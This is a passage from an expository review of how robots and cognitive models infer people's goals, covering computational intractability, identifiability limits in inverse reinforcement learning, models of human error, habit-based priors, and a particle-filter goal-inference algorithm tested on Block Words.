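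One such action is easy to explain, but when there are hundreds, a choice that explains one action can rule out the explanation of another. In Blokpoel's construction, a combination of goals has a probability above zero only if it explains every action, which means it also solves the puzzle. A program that always found the most probable combination quickly would therefore also solve 3SAT and every other problem in NP quickly.

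The observer in this proof already knows how probable each action is under the relevant goals. So the difficulty comes entirely from combining goals, and a faster planner wouldn't remove it.

### Which restrictions help

Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, examined which restrictions would make the problem tractable. Their standard was fixed-parameter tractability, which an algorithm meets if its running time grows very quickly only with the restricted quantities and slowly with everything else. Such an algorithm can handle large problems if the restricted quantities are small in practice.

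Zeppi and Blokpoel summarise the results for five quantities: |G|, g, the number of actions the observer sees, the number of actions available at each step, and 1 − p, where p is the probability of the best explanation. When 1 − p is small, one combination of goals is far more probable than any other.

| Quantities that are small | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, available actions and goal variables | No |
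| Observed actions, available actions and values per goal variable | No |
| Goal variables and values per goal variable | Yes |
| 1 − p and values per goal variable | Yes |

Seeing only a few actions doesn't make the inference easier, even though there is less behaviour to explain. Blokpoel's thesis argues that a single action can depend on all of a person's goals at once, so inferring goals from one action can be as hard as the full problem. (This assumes the dependence is written as a rule, since a table with a row for every combination of goals would itself be exponentially long.) Seeing many actions may not help either, because the person might have done the extra ones whatever their goals. Limiting the available actions also fails, since the 3SAT proof needs only actions that either happen or don't.

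The observer can check every combination of goal values if there are few goal variables and each takes few values. For example, five variables with three values each give 243 combinations. But three variables with 1,000 values each give a billion, and limiting the number of values isn't enough on its own because the proof uses only two per variable.

The last row of the table covers unambiguous behaviour, where one explanation is far more probable than all the others and an algorithm can rule out most alternatives early. Whether behaviour is unambiguous depends on the person and on when the robot has to act. In the kitchen, no goal stood out until the second step.

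Blokpoel draws a testable prediction from his own version of these results. People should infer several goals quickly when there are few of them or when one combination stands out. Otherwise, they should be slow or make mistakes. If they are still fast and accurate in those harder cases, either people don't infer goals this way or some other restriction makes the problem easy.

A robot may not be able to save work by ignoring the goals it doesn't need to know about. In *Intentional communication*, Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues studied people who are trying to tell someone something while also pursuing other goals, such as a driver who signals that another car's lights are off while staying on the road. The receiver only wants to know the message, but has to consider possible combinations of the driver's other goals because they also affect what the driver does. A clear message guarantees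 a tractable problem if there are few other goals, but not if there are many. A robot is in much the same position as the receiver when someone who is cooking waves at it.

### Would an approximate answer do?

Many researchers reply that people don't compute exact posteriors, and that a rough answer should take much less computation. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this isn't true in general. They consider the problem of finding the most probable explanation in a network of linked variables, of which goal inference is a special case. Earlier proofs had shown that it is NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum. It is even NP-hard to find one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, whether 90% or 1%.

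Blokpoel's construction shows why a rough answer in goal inference may be no easier to find than an exact one. Any combination of goals that leaves even one action unexplained has a probability of zero, so the observer has to solve the whole puzzle to find any possible combination.

People also mean different things by approximation. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, distinguish explanations that are almost as probable as the best one, explanations that resemble it, and procedures that will probably find it. An answer can be good in one of these ways and bad in another. If someone wants coffee with sugar, "coffee" resembles the right answer and would be quite useful to a robot. "Washing the cup" might be almost as probable as the right answer after two observed steps, but a robot that acted on it would take the cup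 away.

Random sampling is the most common method of the third kind. An observer could draw random settings for things it can't see, such as whether the person has eaten, find the best explanation for each setting and take a majority vote. A closer vote requires more samples. With two competing explanations, about 150 samples are enough to pick the right one 95% of the time if it wins 60% of the votes. If it wins only 50.1%, the same calculation gives about 1.5 million.

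Kwisthout and van Rooij show that a few samples are enough when each variable has few values, the links between variables are mostly local, and the unseen variables rarely change which explanation is best. They found some theoretical support for the idea that people's beliefs meet the third condition, but knew of no experiments that confirmed it. They also argue that anyone who claims that an approximation makes a Bayesian model tractable should define the approximation, say which features of a situation make it fast, prove that they do, and give evidence that real situations have them.

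Another defence is that people only behave as if they were calculating probabilities. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compare them to birds, which can fly without knowing any aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, consider five ways to interpret "as if" and conclude that none avoids the problem. If people reliably reach the answers that a Bayesian model predicts, some process in their heads must produce those answers in time, whatever form it takes. They add that claims that soap bubbles or folding proteins solve NP-hard problems quickly have not held up. The defence would be little use to a robot's designer anyway, who has to write a program that finishes in time.

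### Whether everyday life is easier

However, the hardness results show only that no algorithm is fast on every possible input, including inputs constructed to encode logic puzzles. People in a kitchen don't choose their actions that way, so this tells us little about how hard it is to infer their goals. Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and work well in practice, but they argue that this happens only on inputs with some helpful structure, and that modellers should say what the structure is. Both sides can therefore agree that goal inference is often easy. The open questions are why it is easy and whether the reason still holds when there are thousands of goals.

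Block Words satisfies the condition in the third row of the table because the hidden word is a single variable and the dictionary keeps the number of possible words manageable. In a household, something else would have to limit the number of possible goals.

Culture is one possibility. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that people make one another easier to understand by imitating each other, teaching their children and following norms. He calls this mindshaping, and thinks it is what makes it computationally feasible to work out what others are thinking. For example, where it is the custom, guests put their knife and fork together on the plate when they have finished eating.

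Zeppi and Blokpoel tested this idea by matching each effect of mindshaping to one of the five quantities. Rituals might limit how many actions an observer sees, though only in ritual settings. A shared repertoire of behaviour could limit the actions available at each step. Habits and customs might lead people to pursue fewer goals at once, which would reduce |G|. Norms and teaching could make behaviour less ambiguous and so reduce 1 − p. But Zeppi and Blokpoel found no mindshaping process that limits g, the number of values per goal variable, and every known tractability result requires g to be small.

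People in the same culture share many of their goals, but that doesn't leave an observer with fewer possibilities. If everyone in a house has the same 1,000 possible goals, the observer still has to consider all 1,000.

This analysis depends on how we represent the goals. Suppose a person has 1,000 possible desires and acts on two of them at a time. We can represent this with two variables that have 1,000 values each, which makes g large, or with 1,000 variables that each mark whether one desire is present, which makes g only 2 but |G| large. Neither version meets the condition that both g and |G| be small, so the missing limit on g amounts to a missing limit on the number of possible desires.

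Habits that keep people to one or two goals at a time don't meet the formal standard, but they could still make the problem feasible for a large computer. There are 499,500 ways to choose two desires out of 1,000, and at the speed assumed earlier, the bounded planner could compare them all over ten actions in about eight minutes. For three desires at a time, it would need almost two days. If any combination were possible, there would be about 10³⁰¹ candidates.

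Zeppi and Blokpoel suggest that the missing limit might come from an undiscovered mindshaping process, or from a mental process that selects the relevant goals from all the possible ones. The second option faces the relevance problem, a well-known difficulty in philosophy and artificial intelligence. Almost any fact could matter, so it is hard to see how a mind could pick out the relevant goals without first considering all the others.

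## Why behaviour alone cannot pick one goal out of thousands

Even a robot with unlimited computing power, which could compare every goal on its list, might not be able to tell which one a person has, because people's actions often fit many goals equally well. It would need more evidence to choose between them.

### How much evidence a thousand goals need

Suppose the true goal is on the list, all goals start out equally probable, and each action is ten times as likely under the true goal as under any other. With three goals, the posterior probability of the true goal after one action is 10 / (10 + 1 + 1), or 83%. With 1,000 goals, it is 10 / (10 + 999), or about 1%. The action favours the true goal over each alternative by the same factor in both cases, but the longer list has 999 alternatives instead of two.

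| Actions seen | 3 goals | 1,000 goals | 1 million goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 98% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 91% | 1% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of goals requires only about one more action, so even with a million goals the robot would be 91% sure after seven. If each action were only twice as likely under the true goal as under any other, the robot would need five actions to pass 90% with three goals and 14 with 1,000 goals, but someone making breakfast easily performs that many.

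Not every action counts against every other goal, because some goals share the same steps. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 goals, such as making coffee, several kinds of tea, instant noodles or a hot-water bottle, begin with filling the kettle and switching it on. These steps are equally likely under all 20 goals, so observing them can rule out the other 980 but can't raise the probability of any of the 20 above 5%. Longer lists tend to contain more goals that share steps, because they distinguish coffee from coffee with sugar, and coffee for oneself from coffee for a guest.

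Researchers who redesign environments to make goals easier to recognise measure this using worst-case distinctiveness. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) defines it as the largest number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines it for a pair of goals as the length of the longest opening sequence that a plan for one shares with a plan for the other. Plans for making coffee with and without sugar might share every step but the last. Adding goals to a list can increase worst-case distinctiveness but never reduce it, because all the old pairs are still there.

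A robot can at least give more weight to distinctive evidence. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) does this with landmarks, which are facts that must become true on the way to a goal. A landmark's weight is one divided by the number of candidate goals that share it. In the kettle example, hot water would have a weight of 1/20, while ground coffee in the filter would have a weight of 1 if only one goal required it. But the robot still has to wait for the person to reach for the coffee, and by then there is less left to help with. Patel and Chernova (2026) make this criticism in *Robots That Take Initiative*. A robot that infers a goal from current actions alone helps only once its belief concentrates on one goal, which in a large goal space may leave no time to act.

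### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has a related problem, even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the version that Ruiz-Serra and Harré present, a reward function R qualifies if, for every alternative action a,

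(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P₁ contains the probabilities of moving between states when the person takes their usual action, and Pₐ contains the corresponding probabilities for the alternative. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to someone who sticks to the policy. So the condition is that departing from the policy for one step never leads, on average, to better states.

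If two reward functions meet this condition, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. Ng and Russell narrowed the choice by preferring reward functions in which a single departure from the observed behaviour loses a lot of reward and the rewards themselves are small. These are sensible tie-breakers, but the designer chooses them, and they are not evidence about the person.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change the person's preferences. Other changes to the rewards alter what the person seems to want. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that, for people who follow the Boltzmann rule in a fixed environment, even unlimited data on their behaviour can't rule out an extra reward that depends on a "potential", a number attached to each state.

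For example, suppose rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay. We could change a person's reward function by adding 9 units when they enter the kitchen, subtracting 1 for each further step they stay there, and subtracting 10 on the step when they leave. These changes cancel out however long the person stays. If they leave on the next step, the loss of 10 is worth 9 at the time they entered, which cancels the 9 they gained. The new reward function therefore predicts exactly the same behaviour as the old one, but an observer who took it literally would conclude that this person likes entering kitchens and dislikes leaving them.

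Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the robot uses the inferred goal. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that many methods can safely ignore it because every reward function that fits the behaviour would serve their purpose equally well. Problems appeared when researchers used an inferred reward function in a new environment. If the tea and the biscuits are on the same shelf, a robot that only has to keep the person's path clear doesn't need to know which one they want, but it does once someone moves the biscuits to another shelf.

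Economists face the same difficulty when they infer preferences from a series of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at the same softmax choice probabilities and that both assume people choose rationally. One way to determine the rewards is to assume that the reward for one action is known in every state. For example, an economist might set the reward for doing nothing to zero. This would be a poor assumption in a home, where someone sitting still may be enjoying the rest.

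### When rationality is also unknown

An observer could remove much of this ambiguity by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that would remain.

The premise is that a person's behaviour depends on a reward function and a "planner", neither of which an observer can see. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blind spots. The observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from the policy.

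They then make the problem as easy as possible by letting the observer know the person's whole policy. The observer can already predict everything the person would do, so further watching is pointless. Every possible reward function still fits, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy.

Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable result. A robot can't rule out high regret by hedging, because for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions.

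The usual remedy for results like this is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it down. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But the first three explanations in the table below need only a few lines of code beyond the policy, so they are among the simplest possible.

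| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Acts this way whatever they want |
| To do exactly what they do | Always takes the most rewarding action |
| To avoid exactly what they do | Always takes the least rewarding action |
| What they really want | With their real mixture of sense and bias |
| The opposite of what they really want | With that mixture reversed |

The last two rows are about equally simple, since one turns into the other by adding two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who likes coffee and chooses fairly sensibly from someone who hates coffee and chooses perversely.

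Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the first three, because it would have to specify every bias exactly, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Neither point helps a robot's designer much. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the true one, and nobody knows how to write the special language without already knowing what people want.

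In most of science, a tie like this wouldn't matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, points out that no data can separate two theories that make identical predictions, but we can use either one to predict. A robot designed to help must also choose how to act, and it would bring the cup under one theory and take it away under the other.

The kitchen robot avoided this problem because its designer had ruled out the perverse explanation. In the Boltzmann rule, reversing the sign of β and of every cost leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Modellers require β to be positive, which assumes that people tend to pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it concerns what counts as reasonable behaviour and no observation could establish it.

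### Separating wants from mistakes

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital. He too imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem, but thinks it is far from solved.

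He argues that a perfect model of someone's behaviour would only let a machine copy them. To do better than the person, the machine has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so the goal it infers depends on its model of error. Models are usually judged by how accurately they predict behaviour, but this doesn't help when a want and a mistake would lead to the same action. Suppose someone eats biscuits every night and regrets it every morning. The complete table of their behaviour includes both the eating and the regret, but doesn't show which is the mistake.

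Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. Results from Google Maps support this. Rawat and Rust describe how its researchers used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to infer what travellers want from a route, and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. Christiano doubts that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company. In a household, finding a cup is about as narrow a problem as finding a route, but deciding whether to hide the biscuits is a broader one.

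### What people assume about one another

People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree with each other. Since their result applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that weren't learned from observation.

One possible source of these assumptions is the observer's own mind. Langley and colleagues report that people understand others partly by asking what they themselves would do or feel in the same situation. This could avoid the need for an explicit theory of error, because someone who gets distracted easily can recognise distraction without being able to define it. But it assumes that the two minds are alike. A robot doesn't start with a human mind, so its designer would have to supply the assumptions or train it on human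 judgements.

Those judgements also vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 experiment on a puzzle about risky choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The assumptions people share are probably enough to tell whether someone likes or hates coffee, but they may not settle the question about the biscuits.

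### Models of human mistakes

Another reply is to model mistakes more accurately. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, by Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, covers three kinds. A person can confuse their goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or do something they didn't intend. In one puzzle, an agent has to collect a coloured gem, and the gems may be behind locked doors. The agent uses a key too early and can no longer reach the red gem. Human observers and the new model both inferred that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, but a standard Boltzmann model shifted toward the yellow gem, the only one the agent could reach without a key.

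The model's inferences correlated at 0.88 with those of 18 people in the gem puzzle, and at 0.89 with those of 27 people in a version of Block Words. However, there were only three gems or five words to choose from, and the researchers fitted the model's parameters separately to each animation. A longer list would make mistakes harder to interpret. If "cwoer" can be a misspelling of "cower", then "trail" can be a misspelling of "trial", so an observer with a whole dictionary who sees "trail" has to consider both words.

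An inaccurate model of people's mistakes can also mislead an observer. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares several kinds of irrational behaviour in simulations, where assuming the wrong kind reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards far more than the irrationality itself did. Some kinds even made inference easier when the observer knew about them. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

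Observers can also be wrong about people's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) uses the example of someone buying peanuts at a supermarket. If the shopper never noticed a cheaper pack, a robot that assumes they did may infer a taste for expensive peanuts. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst for their true reward among the options the robot thinks they had, and this ordinary modelling error leads the robot to update strongly toward the opposite reward.

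*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that tiny biases in a model of human behaviour, if constructed for that purpose, can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and supports this with simulated and human data. Under those conditions, a more accurate psychological model leads to better inference, although someone still has to decide what counts as an error.

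### Context and personal history

The arithmetic at the start of this section gave all 1,000 goals equal probability, which is rarely accurate for a person the robot knows. Suppose someone has coffee at eight o'clock on half of all mornings, so that coffee starts with a prior of 50% at that hour. A single action that is ten times as likely under coffee as under any other goal raises this to 91%. With equal priors this took four such actions, so knowing the habit replaces three actions. Priors also help when the actions fit several goals equally well. If coffee is ten times as common as each of the other 19 goals that begin with the kettle, its probability after the shared steps is 34% instead of 5%.

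A strong prior does little harm when the person wants something else. Suppose the robot gives coffee a 50% prior, the other 999 goals share the rest equally, and the person wants one of those. After four actions, the robot would be 83% sure of the right goal, compared with 91% if it had never learned the coffee habit. The greater risk is that it brings coffee after seeing only one action.

Several recent robots use this kind of information. *COOPERA* (2025) has a model suggest five possible intentions based on the time of day, what the person is doing, their inferred personality and what they wanted earlier. The robot in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) stores preferences as text, so when someone asks for afternoon tea, it can take into account that they earlier said they prefer sugar-free drinks.

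In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how much a memory of someone's routine helps. They note that one person who takes out a mug may want coffee and another may want hot water for tea, and nothing in the scene shows which. Their system keeps a written description of a routine's stages, the cues that call for help at each stage, and the events that lead from one stage to the next. A model that can interpret video revises the description every evening.

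The researchers recorded one person having breakfast at a desk on five days and labelled the moments when a robot should help with any of six tasks, such as bringing the milk. Models without a memory mostly did nothing, and hardly improved over the five days. With the memory, the delay before the system first chose the right task fell from about five seconds to one. When the person switched to a different routine, the old memory at first made the system perform worse than a model with no memory. After one evening's update, it performed as well as a memory built from scratch on the new routine. This is encouraging, but a test with one person and six tasks can't show how well the method would work with thousands of goals.

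Patel and Chernova tested a broader system, GAP, on several weeks of activity in three simulated households. GAP learns which goals a household pursues and when, so it can prepare for goals the person hasn't started on yet. With a simulated user who adapted to the robot, it saved a net 17.7% of the user's actions, while a robot that knew the future saved 44.4%. A language model that only read up to 14 days of history created far more work for the user than it saved. So a record of someone's habits is useful only if the robot can work out what to do with it and when.

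When GAP helped with future goals, it relied on the user's habits because it had no current evidence. About 53% of its actions toward these goals were useful, compared with 62% for goals the user was already pursuing. The user was simulated and had fixed goals, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone's desires change.

All these systems assume that the past is a good guide to the present and that the robot has interpreted the past correctly. A long history can show that someone nearly always eats biscuits at ten in the evening, which helps a great deal in predicting what they will do. But history is only more behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already had all of that, so it can't show whether the person would want the robot to bring the biscuits. Asking them could help, though the robot would have to interpret the answer too.

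### Inferring desires from other desires

People also want many things they never get a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, although he has never met the cousin or seen them near a scorpion. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly wants, such as staying healthy.

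His proposal is to extend inverse planning from actions to desires. People often want one thing because they think it will help them get another, so an observer who knows some of their desires and beliefs can work out others. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values the outcome for its own sake. The impact on another outcome x is the expected value of how x turns out if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't happen. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The expected value is −5 with the vaccination and −20 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her even if she gets nothing else from it. If she thought she was immune, the vaccination would be worth nothing to her.

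This would answer Jara-Ettinger's objection that a reward alone doesn't explain why someone wants something. A robot that knew why Miriam got vaccinated could infer that she would also like people with the flu to keep their distance. In the kitchen, a robot that knew someone wanted coffee to stay awake could suggest tea when the coffee ran out. If it knew they wanted to go to sleep early, it could give coffee a low prior before they moved. Links like these could replace thousands of separate priors with a few basic desires and a model of how the world works.

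The proposal assumes that people's desires mostly fit together in this way and that the observer knows their beliefs. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience research suggesting that the brain calculates expected values on a common scale. This supports the general idea, but comparing options on a common scale doesn't guarantee that a person's desires are consistent. He also has not tested a system that infers one desire from another. The inference is less certain in reverse, because Miriam might get vaccinated to protect her grandmother or because her employer requires it.

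The method also needs the same normative assumptions as inverse planning, because it treats people as roughly rational in both what they want and what they do. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a desire rests on a false belief. For example, someone may want to smoke only because they think it will hardly affect their health. A robot could correctly infer both the desire and the belief and still not know whether to fetch the cigarettes.

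## Proposing candidate goals instead of listing them all

An observer can avoid comparing every possible goal if something in the scene suggests a few likely ones. Someone who sees a friend fill the kettle thinks of tea or coffee, and probably never considers whether the friend wants to mend a bicycle. In the model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, these suggestions come from subgoals, which are outcomes a person brings about on the way to something else. People who have often seen boiling water lead to tea learn to associate the two, so tea comes to mind without a search. This is one answer to the relevance problem in familiar settings.

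Association makes mistakes, however, because it ignores how the person has been acting. If they boil the water and then put the tea away in the cupboard, the boiled water still suggests tea, although hardly anyone who wanted tea would do that. The model therefore works in two steps. First, a procedure called a proposal quickly suggests a few candidate goals from cues in the situation. Inverse planning then checks whether someone with each goal would have acted as the person did.

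### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm is a particle filter, a method that keeps a small weighted collection of hypotheses and reweights, drops and adds to them as evidence arrives. Here each hypothesis is a goal. The designer chooses how many to keep, N, which can be as low as two. After every action, the program goes through six steps:

1. It proposes N new goals, using the latest action and the current state as cues.
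2. For each new goal, it simulates how someone with that goal would have planned, from the first action to the latest.
3. It gives each new goal a weight, using the formula below.
4. It updates the simulated plans for the goals it already had, and multiplies the weight of each by the probability of the latest action under that goal.
5. It draws N goals at random from the old and new ones together, favouring those with high weights. This is called resampling.
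6. It merges any copies of the same goal and adds up their weights.

The weight of a new goal is

weight = P(goal) × P(actions so far | goal) / Q(goal | latest action, state)

The numerator is the prior times the likelihood, and Q is the probability that the proposal generates this goal. The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, estimate the posteriors. Any goal outside the collection has an estimated probability of zero.

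An old goal needs only one multiplication because its weight already reflects the earlier actions. The program has to check a new goal against all the actions so far, so in principle the work grows with the square of the number of actions. In practice it grows roughly in proportion to that number, because the program can reuse earlier calculations when the same goal comes up again.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate this with Block Words, where towers spell words from top to bottom. Someone puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", and the proposal completes "ink" to "pink". Then the person stacks "t" on "p". The tower still reads "ink", so the proposal suggests "pink" as strongly as before. But someone spelling "pink" would now have to take the "t" off to use the "p". Stacking the "t" is therefore improbable if the goal is "pink", so that goal's weight falls and resampling removes it.

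As an example with made-up numbers, suppose "t" was on "s", and the program gave "pink" and "sink" equal weights. Moving "t" frees the "s", so the move might have a probability of 0.3 under "sink" and 0.01 under "pink". "Sink" would then be 30 times as probable as "pink". If the program drew two goals from just these two, there would be about a 6% chance of drawing "pink" at least once. The proposal might generate "pink" again later, but the new copy would also get a low weight, because the program would check it against the move that covered the "p".

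### Correcting for what comes to mind easily

The division by Q keeps a goal from seeming probable just because the proposal produces it often. Suppose "pink" and "sink" have equal priors and explain the actions equally well, but the proposal produces "pink" three times as often. Out of 100 samples, about 75 will be "pink" and 25 "sink". Without the division, merging the copies would give "pink" a probability of about 75%. Dividing the weight of each "pink" by 0.75 and each "sink" by 0.25 makes the two totals roughly equal.

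Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010), in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*, analysed what happens without this correction. An observer who thinks of a few hypotheses and then applies Bayes' rule to them behaves like a Bayesian whose prior is the real prior multiplied by the probability of thinking of each hypothesis. A household robot could make the same error. If coffee is three times as common as tea, and the robot also proposes it three times as often, then unless it divides by the proposal probability, it would treat coffee as nine times as probable as tea before seeing any evidence.

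The division can't correct for a goal that the proposal never suggests, because that goal has no weight. People have this problem too. Bonawitz and Griffiths gave 40 students a short story about teachers predicting which children would win a game. In one version the teachers lined the children up by height, and in the other by shirt colour. The students then studied blocks that sometimes lit one another up, and had to work out the hidden rule, which was that stronger blocks light weaker ones. Of those who had read about height, 65% worked it out, compared with 35% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But when the researchers showed everyone the rule next to three wrong ones, the two groups rated it about equally, at 5.3 and 5.6 out of 7. The story seems to have affected which rules came to mind but not how plausible people found them.

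Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2016), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, describe the same pattern more generally. People reason in a nearly Bayesian way when they can see the possible hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to come up with their own. The maze and food-truck experiments gave people the candidate goals, so the close agreement between people's judgments and Bayesian models may not carry over to a kitchen, where observers have to think of the possible goals themselves.

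### The Block Words experiment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people in the US, and each watched eight of 16 animated scenes. At several pauses, participants typed any words they thought the person in the scene might be spelling, and removed guesses they no longer believed. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, which discouraged long lists.

The scenes came in four types, designed so that different ways of guessing would give different answers.

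| Type of scene | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bottom-up friendly | The person builds the word more or less in order, so completing the latest tower is enough |
| Irrational alternatives | An action makes an obvious completion irrational, as with "pink" |
| Garden paths | The first few actions suggest a plausible but wrong word |
| Uncommon words | The word is long or rare, such as "wizard" or "chump" |

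The researchers compared people's guesses with those of three methods: the full algorithm (the hybrid), exact inference over every word in the dictionary (up to 807 in a scene), and the proposal alone, which completes words without planning. If a participant listed four words, they assigned each a probability of 25%.

They measured similarity by intersection over union. This measure takes the smaller of the two probabilities that people and the model gave each word, adds these up over all words, and divides the total by the sum of the larger probabilities. If people are split equally between "make" and "take" while a model is certain of "take", the smaller probabilities add up to 0.5 and the larger ones to 1.5, so the score is 0.33. Identical guesses would score 1. Correlation, the more usual measure, would have made the models look better than they were, because people and models both give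 most of the dictionary a probability of zero.

| Compared with people's guesses | Score |
|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 |
| Proposal alone | 0.30–0.32 |
| Other people | 0.44 |

The score for other people comes from repeatedly splitting the participants into two halves and comparing the halves. A score of 0.44 means that about 61% of the probability was on the same words. This overlap is about 52% for the best version of the hybrid and 47% for exact inference. The hybrid was therefore slightly closer to people than the other models were, but all the models fell some way short of predicting people as well as other people did.

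Individual scenes give clearer evidence that people both propose goals and check them. In one scene, the person stacked "m" on "f". Participants judged that this made "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". The hybrid and exact inference gave the same result, but the proposal alone did not. Across all the scenes with irrational alternatives, people and the hybrid were considerably more accurate than the proposal alone, which is hard to explain unless people think about plans.

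People's mistakes suggest that they don't consider every word. In a garden-path scene, the first few moves led both people and the hybrid to overestimate the probability of "atom" and "custom". In another scene, someone was spelling "chump", but the blocks also suggested "jump" and "hump". Exact inference gave "chump" a noticeable probability two actions before the end, while most people didn't think of it, and the hybrid didn't propose it, until the last action.

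One reason for caution about these comparisons is that the researchers excluded 175 of the 800 responses, 139 of them because the participant added guesses but never removed any. These participants had probably misunderstood the task, but excluding them also removed the people who behaved least like a filter.

The hybrid's advantage also depends on its proposal. The researchers tried four. The simplest picks a tower at random, favouring those that look like part of a word, and completes it. The hybrid scored between 0.29 and 0.32 with this proposal, about the same as exact inference. The main comparison used a proposal that starts with the tower the person has just built. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, it checks whether the person moved a block to reach one underneath. If that fails too, it picks a tower at random. The researchers chose this proposal partly because it best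 matched the same participants' guesses, so some of the hybrid's advantage may come from this tuning.

### Why two candidates might be enough

The hybrid resembled people most when it kept only two candidates, although it scored almost as high with five to 50. With two candidates, the amount of variation in its answers was also closest to that in people's. Two seems very few, since statisticians often use hundreds or thousands of samples to approximate a posterior.

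In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue that taking very few samples can be the best policy when each one takes time. Suppose the evidence makes tea 80% probable and coffee 20%. Always choosing tea would be right 80% of the time. Drawing one sample with these probabilities and choosing whichever drink comes up would be right 68% of the time. Taking the majority of three samples raises this to 74%. Further samples help less and less, and the time might be better used on the next decision.

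This could explain people's behaviour in a word game, but it isn't a reason for a robot's designer to use only two candidates. A computer can draw more samples with little effort, and bringing someone the wrong pan of hot water is worse than typing the wrong word. In Block Words, keeping more candidates hardly changed the hybrid's average accuracy, but it made the results much more consistent. The probability it gave to the correct word had a standard deviation between runs of 0.22 with two candidates and 0.05 with 50.

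People also seem to think of new goals less often than the algorithm does. The algorithm proposes them after every action, so with many candidates it tends to avoid the garden paths. Participants held on to their early guesses for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may decide when it is worth thinking of new goals, and may also forget some of what they saw.

### Being right

A robot needs to infer the correct goal, even when people would guess wrong. The researchers measured accuracy as the average probability that a method assigned to the correct word and timed the methods on a laptop.

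| Method | Probability given to the correct word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 0.153 | 7.31 |
| Hybrid, 2 candidates | 0.177 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid, 50 candidates | 0.178 | 0.95 |
| Proposal alone, 50 candidates | 0.146 | 0.003 |

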